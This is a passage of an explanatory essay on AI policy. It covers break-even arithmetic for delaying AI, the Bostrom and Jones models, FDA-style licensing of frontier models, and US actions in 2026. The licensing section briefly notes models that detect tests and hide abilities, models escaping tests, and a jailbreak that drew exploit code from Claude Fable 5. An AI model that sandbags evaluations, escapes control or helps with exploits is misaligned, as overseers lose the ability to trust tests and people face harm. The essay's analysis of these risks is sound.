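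Zach Stein-Perlman replied in the comments that a police state was extremely unlikely, because governments would rather give up the pause. He added that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause doesn't depend on making it indefinite. Barnett pointed out that about a quarter of the world's people already live under closed autocracies. Alexander, reporting on the debate, noted that California had nearly stopped building houses without becoming a police state, which makes it easier to imagine a long pause without tyranny.

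David Manheim, another participant, objected that a moratorium need not stop all AI development. Governments could permit particular systems once experts judged them safe, much as the ban on testing nuclear bombs left room for research on power plants. He thought it "foolhardy" to refuse to build a stop button just because people might not need more time, and he doubted governments could build one later in an emergency.

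The option-value calculation should include the risk that a pause becomes permanent. In the earlier example, waiting was worth $320 billion and allowing the technology now was worth $220 billion. If a permanent pause is worth nothing, waiting is still better as long as the chance of one is below about 31 percent. Above that, the government should allow the technology now, even though it can't undo the decision.

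If extinction is a possible outcome, the limit would be much higher, because people could not reverse it as they can a bad law. Repeal may take a long time, though. The Jones Act has lasted for more than a century, and American regulators kept ALARA for about fifty years before proposing to drop it. The deaths of people waiting for a cure are also irreversible. But a government can lift a restriction quickly, as the Trump administration did with its ban on Claude Fable once Anthropic promised extra safeguards. A pause that expires unless legislators renew it would make it easier to change course than one that lasts until somebody proves AI safe.

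## When an overcautious regulator is worth its cost: the arithmetic

Critics of the FDA count the patients who die while a drug waits for approval. If they also want to delay AI, they have to count the people who would die while AI waits. The same test works for both. A restriction is worth having if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance of disaster without the restriction, r is the share of that chance the restriction removes, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost of the delay. Rearranging gives the break-even probability:

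break-even p = C / (r × L)

The restriction is worthwhile if disaster is more likely than the break-even probability. If that probability comes out above 100 percent, the restriction can't be worthwhile even if disaster is certain without it.

### A drug and a superintelligence

As an invented example, suppose a million patients would take a new drug, and there is a 1 percent chance that it kills one in a thousand of them. A regulator can spend a year on a check that would certainly catch the problem, so r is 1.

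Deaths prevented: 1% × 1 × 1,000 = 10

If the drug would save 10,000 people a year, the check causes a thousand times as many deaths as it prevents. The break-even probability is 1,000 percent, so waiting a year would be a mistake even if the drug were certain to kill a thousand patients. For a hay fever pill that saves nobody's life, the same check might well be worthwhile.

The check is easier to justify when the possible disaster is bigger. If there were a 1 percent chance that the drug would kill all one million patients, the check would save 10,000 lives on average, as many as would die because of it. Few drugs could do more harm than that, but a superintelligence might kill everyone.

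About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a restriction that delays it by ten years would result in 60 million deaths. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, so the restriction would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowers the chance of extinction by 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the delay would result in 600 million deaths, and the restriction would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 7 percentage points.

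| Deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to ten years' delay | Break-even fall in risk | Break-even p if the delay removes half the risk | Break-even p if it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 60 million | 0.7 points | 1.5% | 7% |
| All | 600 million | 7 points | 15% | 73% |

Someone can therefore reject the drug check and accept the AI delay without changing principles. But the test doesn't always support delaying AI. Someone who thinks that extinction is 10 percent likely, that a delay would remove a tenth of that risk, and that AI would end nearly all death should oppose the delay.

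The number of lives lost to a delay depends on what the restriction covers. If governments stopped only the most capable new models, and existing AI could still provide four-fifths of the medical benefits, the delay would lead to a fifth as many deaths. The expected loss also depends on p, because people who die during a delay would have lived longer only if AI had gone well. Someone who thinks disaster is 95 percent likely should count only a twentieth of C.

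### When a restriction raises the risk

A badly designed AI rule could make a disaster more likely, for instance by moving development to a less careful country, in which case r would be negative. A slow drug review, by contrast, doesn't make the drug more poisonous.

Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 percent and AI would prevent a tenth of deaths. A ten-year delay that removes a tenth of the risk saves 82 million lives on average and loses 60 million, so it passes the test. If the delay instead raises the risk by a tenth, it loses 82 million lives on top of the 60 million, for a total of 142 million.

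The delay may not be worth its cost if it is unclear whether it would lower or raise the risk. If there is a 60 percent chance that it lowers the risk by a tenth and a 40 percent chance that it raises it by a tenth, the average value of r is only 0.02. The expected saving then falls to 16 million lives, well below the cost. If r is actually negative, a larger L only increases the harm from the delay.

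### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom, whose early work on extinction helped start the debate, has since made the most detailed case that delay does serious harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves greatly. The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist.

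In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

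That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets the risk fall each year as safety research advances, and asks how long people should wait. The best wait, in years, is

t = (1/s) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, s is the rate at which research lowers it, m₀ is the yearly death rate now and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. These are some of his results:

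| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Fast research makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow research gives people little in return for waiting.

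The result depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom sets it at 2.5 percent a year because that gives an average of 40 remaining years if everyone is equally likely to die in any given year. But most people are fairly young and will die decades from now, and the world's death rate is only about 0.75 percent. Using that rate in the formula lengthens the optimal wait from 8 months to about 11 years when the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The wait is slightly shorter if one allows for people aging in the meantime. With a 5 percent risk, the formula still favors launching at once.

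The answer also depends on how much people care about the distant future. In Bostrom's basic model, a year of life in the 30th century counts as much as next year. If people discount future years by 3 percent annually, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. With the same discounting, that limit rises to about 72 percent if life after superintelligence is twice as good. Bostrom also allows for caution, since few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. Such caution makes the best wait before launch somewhat longer.

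In another version, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. Bostrom therefore favors moving quickly until someone can build superintelligence, then pausing for months or a few years before its full release. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky would think this pause comes at the most dangerous moment, when the system already exists and may be able to escape.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for a thousand-year life. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit similarly argues that counting people's own healthy years omits their wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end.

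Bostrom replied that concern for children favors waiting but concern for aging parents favors haste. He also said that he would not defend an exclusive focus on existing people as the whole truth, only as one part of a more plausible view. His paper draws no policy conclusion from the models. They are still useful for rebutting anyone who assumes that delay does no harm, but the 97 percent limit comes from comparing superintelligence with never building it, and most supporters of a pause only want to build it later.

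### How much risk wealth is worth

AI might also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction that would justify. Chad Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI raises living standards by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Another year is worth the risk as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

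In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000, so the left side, which is the ratio of the two, is roughly 6. The right side is 10, so people should start using AI. As they grow richer, they have more to lose by dying, so the left side rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

When that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, people should continue for 40 years, ending up 55 times as rich after accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. But many economists use a formula in which well-being approaches a ceiling as income rises. With a typical version, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side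 falls to 5 and they shouldn't start at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

In his second model, people face a single risk of dying, at the moment AI is adopted. With the same ceiling on well-being, raising growth from 2 to 10 percent a year justifies a risk of at most 4.9 percent. Even infinite wealth justifies only 7.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the two together justify a risk of 29 percent. The case against delay therefore depends more on whether AI would cure diseases than on whether it would make people rich.

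This model also treats the choice as now or never. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best if safety research can lower the risk. Tom Houlden added that possibility in an extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024). His original code missed some of the optimal solutions, and in August 2025 he published a correction in which some pauses are worthwhile.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes AI is coming and asks what safety is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that price, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's national output would remove half of that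 removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1 percent of output. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 percent of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

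That spending pays for safety work rather than delay, but we can use the same value of a life to assess mild rules. If AI rules cost the United States 1 percent of its output for ten years, they would cost about $8,500 per person in total. At $10 million per life, cutting each person's risk of death by less than a tenth of a percentage point would offset that cost. Disclosure duties and safety tests should cost far less, so justifying them takes much weaker evidence than justifying a ten-year halt.

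### Future generations and tiny probabilities

The figures for L so far include only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Haggstrom recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies a future of at least 10 quadrillion people. With that value of L, even a delay that causes 600 million deaths breaks even if it lowers the risk by six millionths of a percentage point.

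With stakes that large, people could justify almost any restriction, because nobody could prove the chance of disaster small enough. Haggstrom wants great caution about AI, but he wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally.

One answer is that large stakes also count against restrictions. A treaty with a small chance of causing the disaster it was meant to prevent puts future generations at risk too. Delay also leaves humanity exposed to dangers that superintelligence might remove, such as engineered pandemics. If those dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, a ten-year delay adds about 1 percentage point of risk, and a restriction has to lower the risk from AI by more than that to be worthwhile. The number of future people doesn't change this comparison, because it multiplies the added risk and the reduced risk equally.

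*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-time risk of launching superintelligence against other risks that build up while people wait. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole.

Discounting future lives also limits the stakes. At 3 percent a year, a life a century from now counts for about 5 percent of a life today, and the whole future of a stable population counts for only about 33 years of the present. But a person's date of birth seems a poor reason to care less about her. In Jones's model of infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero, provided that AI doesn't lengthen life. If AI halves the death rate, a low discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

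That second result again depends on assuming the choice is between AI now and no AI ever. If the alternative is AI ten years later, most future generations get the longer lives either way, and counting them favors waiting. They would lose a great deal only if the pause became permanent.

Supporters of AI controls can avoid most of this dispute by counting only living people. The break-even figures are then between about 0.7 and 7 percentage points, similar to risks that people take seriously in medicine. But these supporters have to give evidence for a risk of at least that size, and they can't fall back on a one-in-a-million chance when someone challenges their estimate.

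### Which numbers have evidence behind them

Demographers know the world's population and yearly deaths fairly well. Economists have a reasonable idea of how people trade money against risk, though Jones tests a range of $5 million to $15 million for the value of a life to allow for error.

The share of deaths that AI would prevent is a guess. Six hundred million lives over ten years is an upper limit, because even very good medicine would not prevent every death from accidents and violence, and doctors will make progress without superintelligence. Bostrom expects AI just short of superintelligence not to reduce deaths quickly, partly because new treatments need long clinical trials. Faster drug approval would reduce some of that delay, whatever governments do about AI.

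The main evidence on the chance of disaster is opinion. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. Nobody can check these estimates, or the warnings from people inside AI companies, against a record.

The evidence for r is weaker still. Nobody has measured how much a license, a treaty or a pause lowers the risk from AI, whereas economists can compare drug rules across countries and decades, as Peltzman and Wardell did. Bostrom and Jones both had to assume how much safety work would achieve. If the risk is 5 percent and AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, a ten-year delay has to remove about 15 percent of the risk to break even. If AI would prevent all deaths, even removing the entire risk would not offset the deaths caused by the delay.

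## Licensing AI models the way drugs are approved

A license can lower the risk from AI only if whoever issues it can tell dangerous models from safe ones. Drug regulators have a procedure for doing this with medicines, and many proposals for AI licenses use it as a starting point.

### How a company gets a drug approved

A drug company first tests a new molecule on animals, then needs the FDA's permission to test it on people. Researchers usually look for toxic effects in healthy volunteers before they test whether the drug is safe and works in patients. The company sends the FDA the results and details of how it makes the drug, and the agency decides whether the company may sell it. The FDA also approves a label that lists the drug's uses, doses and risks. Once the drug is on sale, the agency collects reports of side effects and can require more trials, change the label or end sales.

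In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, asks how much of this would carry over to AI. He later developed this draft into a paper with Carson Ezell. He uses "approval regulation" to mean a system in which companies must run experiments on a new product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether they may sell it. Many licenses, such as a barber's, don't require experiments.

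Carpenter explains why companies cooperate with the FDA, without taking a position on whether it does more good than harm. A drug company earns the most from its newest products, so it will soon need the agency's approval again. The agency also wants stronger evidence than companies would, which leads them to run more experiments. Most of the system's cost comes from those experiments, not the final decision.

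Regulators lose much of this power once they approve a product. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research five years later. An AI regulator that let companies release a model before they finished testing it could have a similar problem.

### Proposals since 2017

In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. The idea attracted much more attention after ChatGPT came out. According to Reason, senators and witnesses at a Senate hearing in May 2023 named the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for an AI agency. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the nuclear regulator "a great analogy". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later published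 a framework that proposed a new agency, licenses and more liability for developers.

Researchers made similar proposals that year. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wanted a licensing system based on the FDA's, in which regulators could demand evidence from the companies that develop large models and from those that build products on them. Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards for frontier models, ways for officials to find out what companies were building, and enforcement that could include licenses.

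In the 2023 debate about an AI pause, David Manheim suggested an agency with a fast track for small systems and routine new uses of existing ones. Examiners would study each new frontier model for signs of danger, perhaps by asking it to hack a computer or spread copies of itself. Governments would pause frontier development only until the agency was ready. The fast track would spare most AI products the long wait that critics of the FDA complain about, as long as officials could tell which products belonged on it.

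### Which models to review, and when

A regulator could require approval for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. This threshold is convenient because a company knows how much it will use before training starts. But engineers can sometimes reproduce a large model's abilities in a smaller one. If the regulator goes by abilities instead, someone has to test each model before knowing whether it needs approval.

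Carpenter warns that if a licensing rule covers too many models, examiners will have less time for each and may miss the dangerous ones, while a rule that covers too few will let dangerous models escape review. Low-rank adaptation makes it harder to draw the line, because it lets people change a finished model with little computing power by training a small set of extra numbers. If a firm adapts one licensed model for a thousand customers, it is unclear whether it has made a thousand new products or none. The number of products could grow even faster if AI models learn to build other models.

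Another difficulty is that an AI model can do harm before its release, whereas a drug that a company has shelved is unlikely to hurt anyone. Thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or it may break out of a test, as several models did in 2026. A review shortly before release comes too late to prevent this. The closest parallel in drug regulation is the permission a company needs before it tests a drug on people. An AI company would similarly need permission before a very large training run, and again before it let the new model act on its own on computers connected to the internet.

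Drug companies run and pay for their own trials, and the FDA checks the data. AI companies could likewise test their own models and have the government check the results, or government examiners could do the testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, already has such examiners, though companies work with them voluntarily. Carpenter suggests that AI companies may also end up watching each other. Rivals have the skill to notice problems and an incentive to report them, but they may also exaggerate because they benefit from making a competitor look bad.

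### What would count as passing

The hardest part of licensing AI models may be deciding what evidence is good enough. Carpenter thinks one of the greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI is the lack of good measures of catastrophic risk. Doctors know that many drugs can damage the liver, and how to detect the damage and count the cases, but medicine took a century or more to reach that point.

He illustrates the problem with a simple model from insurance, in which the total harm is the sum of the harm from each accident. If accidents happen at a steady rate, then on average

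expected harm = accidents per year × years × average harm per accident

In an invented example, a million people take a drug each year and one in 50,000 suffers liver failure. That makes 20 cases a year, and if each does $2 million of harm, the total is $40 million a year, which a regulator can compare with the drug's benefits. Carpenter then lists possible AI disasters, such as a system that takes control of power grids or releases a biological weapon, and asks when they would happen and how much harm they would do, but nobody has reliable figures for either.

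Drug regulators also depend on testing the same product on many similar people. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. The calculation works because later patients will resemble those in the trial. An examiner who gets 3,000 harmless answers from an AI model can't conclude that its users will get harmful answers as rarely, because some of them will deliberately search for requests that produce them.

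A cancer trial can measure how many patients are still alive after five years, but an AI model has no single use or dose, and there is no agreed result to measure. The same model may write poems, repair software and answer medical questions, and its ability to find security flaws can help a thief as well as an engineer. A regulator could declare the model safe for one use, but buyers would still use it for others.

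The FDA often approves cancer drugs because they shrink tumors, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Carpenter thinks a model's resistance to jailbreaks (techniques for getting around its safeguards) might serve as a similar early sign. He cites research in which one AI system attacked another and often succeeded in fewer than 20 attempts. But early signs can mislead, as they did with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. A model could resist every known jailbreak and still be dangerous if it acted against its developer's wishes.

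Unlike a molecule, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Running more tests doesn't solve this, because they only measure more precisely how the model behaves in tests. Examiners learn more when a model does something dangerous than when it doesn't. If it breaks into a practice network, they know it can, whereas a model that fails may lack the ability or may be hiding it.

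Carpenter proposes a partial remedy he calls "speculative pathology". People and AI systems would work out in detail how a disaster might happen, much as armies do in war games, so that regulators don't assume the worst past accident is the worst possible one. He warns against banning a technology just because somebody has imagined it ending the world. The exercise could give examiners ideas about what to test, but it wouldn't supply the missing probabilities.

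### After release

An approved drug remains the same molecule, but companies keep updating AI models, and customers connect them to new tools. If every update needed approval, urgent security fixes would have to wait for it. If only major updates needed approval, officials would have to decide what counts as major.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, much faster than a drug company can collect pills from pharmacies. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A regulator could therefore let companies release some hosted models early and monitor them, but it would have to make a final decision about open-weight models before their release.

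Drug regulators have a lot of help with enforcement. Doctors prescribe mostly approved drugs, insurers refuse to pay for others, and police pursue illegal sellers. AI regulators would have no comparable help. Carpenter notes that training frontier models takes enormous amounts of computing power and electricity, which might reveal an unlicensed project. Enforcement would also be easier if only a few companies could afford to build such models, but he expects regulators to have much more trouble if cheaper methods let many small laboratories do it.

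Companies might also move to countries with looser rules. Carpenter thinks governments would need to agree on common tests for AI more than they do for drugs, because a dangerous model can spread across borders. Drug regulation gives some reason for hope. Europe long had looser standards than the United States, but it moved toward the stricter American ones instead of pulling them down.

He concludes that governments shouldn't copy the whole FDA, but could start by requiring companies to register their models and report accidents, then use what they learned to decide whether to require approval. American drug regulation developed this way. Under a 1906 law, officials could act against most drugs only after the drugs went on sale. Safety review before sale followed in 1938. FDA scientists had developed many of their methods for judging whether drugs worked before a 1962 law required proof.

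Carpenter also expects AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules for some time, because companies, professions and officials haven't yet organized themselves around them, but he cautions that this needs more research. Reversing the rules would probably become more difficult as companies built departments to deal with the regulator and their competitors found it harder to enter the market.

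### Ignorance and capture

Katherine Mangu-Ward, the editor of Reason, argues against an FDA for AI mainly on the grounds that nobody knows what effects AI will have. She writes that it might bring a four-hour workweek or destroy the economy. If the leading engineers disagree about what to do, she sees no reason to expect politicians to work it out first. She also points out that the internet developed without its own federal agency.

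Supporters of licensing can argue from the same uncertainty that if nobody knows what a new model will do, somebody should find out before millions of people use it, and a company racing its rivals may not want to spend the time. This is a good argument for compulsory testing but a weaker one for letting officials veto a release, because an official who doesn't know which test results predict a disaster can't use them to decide well.

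Mangu-Ward also fears regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A few companies with billions invested and a long head start would help write the rules. Even rules written in good faith could favor them. A $20 million review would add 2 percent to the cost of a billion-dollar training run but 40 percent to the cost of a $50 million one. Carpenter's study strengthens this objection. He thinks approval works best in an industry with few companies, where a regulator is also likely to hear mostly from the companies it regulates.

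Manheim's fast track would spare small developers most of the cost, at least until they tried to compete at the frontier. Supporters could also publish the tests in advance, so that an established company couldn't persuade officials to hold up a rival.

Delay would matter to large companies too. If a company replaces its best model every six months, a 90-day review would take up half of each model's time as the company's newest, and a 30-day review would take up a sixth.

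Juan Londono of the Cato Institute prefers the existing voluntary tests. In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), he argues that CAISI can already warn officials about dangerous models, and that if a government tightens its rules whenever AI improves, it will keep tightening them. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) gives a supporter's reply, which is that voluntary tests cover only companies that agree to them, and a reckless company can refuse or later withdraw.

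The same article concedes that drug approval fits AI imperfectly, but treats hacking as an exception. A model either can exploit a software flaw or can't, so officials could set a threshold and require a review of any model that crosses it. This seems to be the most workable version of licensing, but it covers only part of what worries AI exceptionalists. A model needs some hacking ability to escape from its developer, and measuring that ability wouldn't tell an examiner whether the model would try to escape.

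### Why a critic of the FDA might want a license

Someone can dislike the FDA and still support a narrow license for AI. Many of its critics object most to the 1962 requirement that companies prove a drug works. An AI regulator could let customers decide whether a model is useful and examine only whether it could cause a catastrophe. It would also review a handful of models a year instead of thousands of drugs.

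The 1938 drug law, which gave the FDA 60 days to object to a new drug, offers a milder design. Under such a deadline, officials couldn't block a product by doing nothing and would have to give a reason and take responsibility for it. The FDA was still able to stop thalidomide under the 60-day limit.

A critic of the FDA who thinks a frontier model could kill billions of people might still accept an equally cautious regulator for AI, because no drug could cause a disaster that large. Some people would even welcome the delays such a regulator would cause.

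### What the American government did in 2026

On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that officials were considering a process in which companies would release new AI models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

The draft executive order was milder. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other partners, and some people in the industry wanted to cut that to 14 days. President Trump was due to sign the order in May, but Lawfare reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand.

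Trump signed a revised order on June 2, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The government now gets access for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models, so the order doesn't require prior approval.

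Ten days later, on June 12, the administration restricted two models anyway. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards released the same day to selected partners. Anthropic couldn't immediately check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Officials acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several older and weaker models could do the same. The company trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard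 Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The ban began as a recall, since Fable was already on sale, but Anthropic then needed the government's permission to bring the model back, which amounted to prior approval. It got permission after changing the product, without having to pass a test that officials had announced in advance. The process therefore included the veto in Carpenter's definition but not the required experiments. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the government also kept people from using Fable for more than two weeks without stopping hackers from doing anything they couldn't already do with those models.

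Anthropic has an obvious interest in that account, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it supported a government power to block models if Congress created a fair and transparent process for using it. It complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It later proposed judging a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes and how easily people could find it. If officials had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they could have used it to decide whether the Amazon report justified a ban.

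In late June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the government. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the administration requested this. A company may find it hard to refuse such a request two weeks after the government has shut down a competitor's model. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander describes the informal rule that companies "voluntarily" hold a model back until they convince the government that its safeguards against hacking are good. In practice this is close to prior approval, but without the formal procedures that Mowshowitz wanted.

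In August the leading companies agreed to a framework for the voluntary reviews Trump had ordered, but the government did not publish it, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to release it. Secrecy can stop companies from training models to pass particular tests, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat every company alike.

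On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. They cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. On December 3 the companies and the administration set the first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

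| Step in 2026 | Did a release need permission? | Prior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 executive order | No, companies may volunteer for review | No |
| Ban on Claude Fable 5 | Yes, before it could return | Yes, but without published tests |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 Sol | Not formally, but the government approved customers | Close to it in practice |
| September accord | No | No |

The accord resembles bank regulation more than drug regulation, since auditors would examine how a company manages its risks. Even if they found a serious weakness, the company could still release its next model without official approval. The White House was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even binding audits would not amount to prior approval unless someone had the power to stop a release.

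## Using slow bureaucracy on purpose to delay AI

Most people who want frontier models to require a license hope that officials will block the dangerous ones and quickly approve the rest. A few people have suggested that an AI agency would be more useful if it did its job badly. They agree with libertarians that regulators stifle the industries they oversee, but they want this to happen to AI.

### "The Regulatory Option"

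"The Regulatory Option," a 2022 post on LessWrong, proposed using slow bureaucracy to delay AI. It appeared soon after Yudkowsky published an essay saying that humanity would almost certainly lose and should try to die with dignity. The post accepted that forecast and looked for ways to gain time. Its title is a pun on financial options. An option to sell a share is worth more the longer it has left to run, and the post said humanity's chances also improved with time.

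He wrote that regulation rarely helps the people it is meant to help but "excels at stalling growth", so he suggested lobbying for an AI version of the FDA. A slightly excessive building code can price poor people out of housing, so its drafters have to be careful, but someone who only wants to delay AI can be careless because nearly every drafting mistake will slow companies further. He therefore wanted vague wording, favors for special interests and wide discretion for officials and courts.

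He also welcomed concerns that he considered trivial next to extinction. If officials made DeepMind fill out forms about jobs, or courts held OpenAI liable for discrimination, their staff would have less time to build superintelligence. He expected a law that covered these concerns to pass more easily, since politicians of both parties could add whatever they liked.

Another LessWrong user, Vaniver, had argued that companies' compliance departments would let dangerous AI through because they couldn't tell it from safe AI. The author thought that people who can't tell the difference would reject both, for the same reason that drug reviewers reject too much. Others had said that AI researchers would defeat any such law. He answered that American regulations seldom depend on the consent of leading experts, and that the attempt was worth making because survival was so unlikely.

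He thought that even if American rules only meant that China built superintelligence a few years later, the delay would be well worth the lobbying. He also thought China might copy the rules, because governments imitate one another. Readers argued over whether Europe's privacy law supported this, since Congress hadn't copied it but California had passed a milder version. AI law has followed a similar pattern. Congress has not copied the European Union's broad AI Act of 2024, but California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Governments that imitate one another therefore don't necessarily copy the parts that cause delay.

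The author guessed that a sufficiently bloated agency would halt AI indefinitely in at least 5 percent of possible worlds. He gave no evidence for the number, and how much it matters depends on how pessimistic he is about AI. If extinction is otherwise certain, the agency saves humanity in 5 percent of worlds. If the risk is 20 percent, the agency lowers it by only 1 percentage point, and people lose the benefits of AI in another 4 percent of worlds. A small side effect could then cancel the whole gain, for example if the agency raised the risk from 20 to about 21 percent in the worlds where it failed to halt AI.

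Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a related objection in the comments on Maxwell Tabarrok's post. He quoted another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, who says that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up. If they are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do. Their best hope is that they are wrong, and then drastic action could ruin a world that would have been fine. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the same reasoning would forbid surgery on a patient who seems likely to die without it. His comparison works if the surgeon knows that the operation usually helps, but whether drastic action on AI would help is in dispute.

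### Alexander's "predictable direction"

Scott Alexander made a milder version of the argument, without asking for bad rules, in a 2023 summary of the debate about an AI pause. Discussing David Manheim's proposal for an agency to examine frontier models, he tried to answer readers who distrust regulators. He wrote that regulation "fails in a predictable direction" because it prevents good things as well as bad ones. American drugs are mostly safe, but few new ones reach patients. San Francisco has few badly designed new houses because it approves few houses of any kind. If AI regulators behaved the same way, he argued, progress would slow enormously, but the AI that people did get would be safe.

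His nuclear example was wrong as he stated it. He wrote that the United States had suffered no major nuclear accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, because the commission let nobody build a plant until 2023. But part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, and dozens of reactors started up after 1975, including that one in 1978. It would be more accurate to say that companies stopped starting new projects, since every reactor that opened between 1975 and 2022 came from a project begun by the late 1970s.

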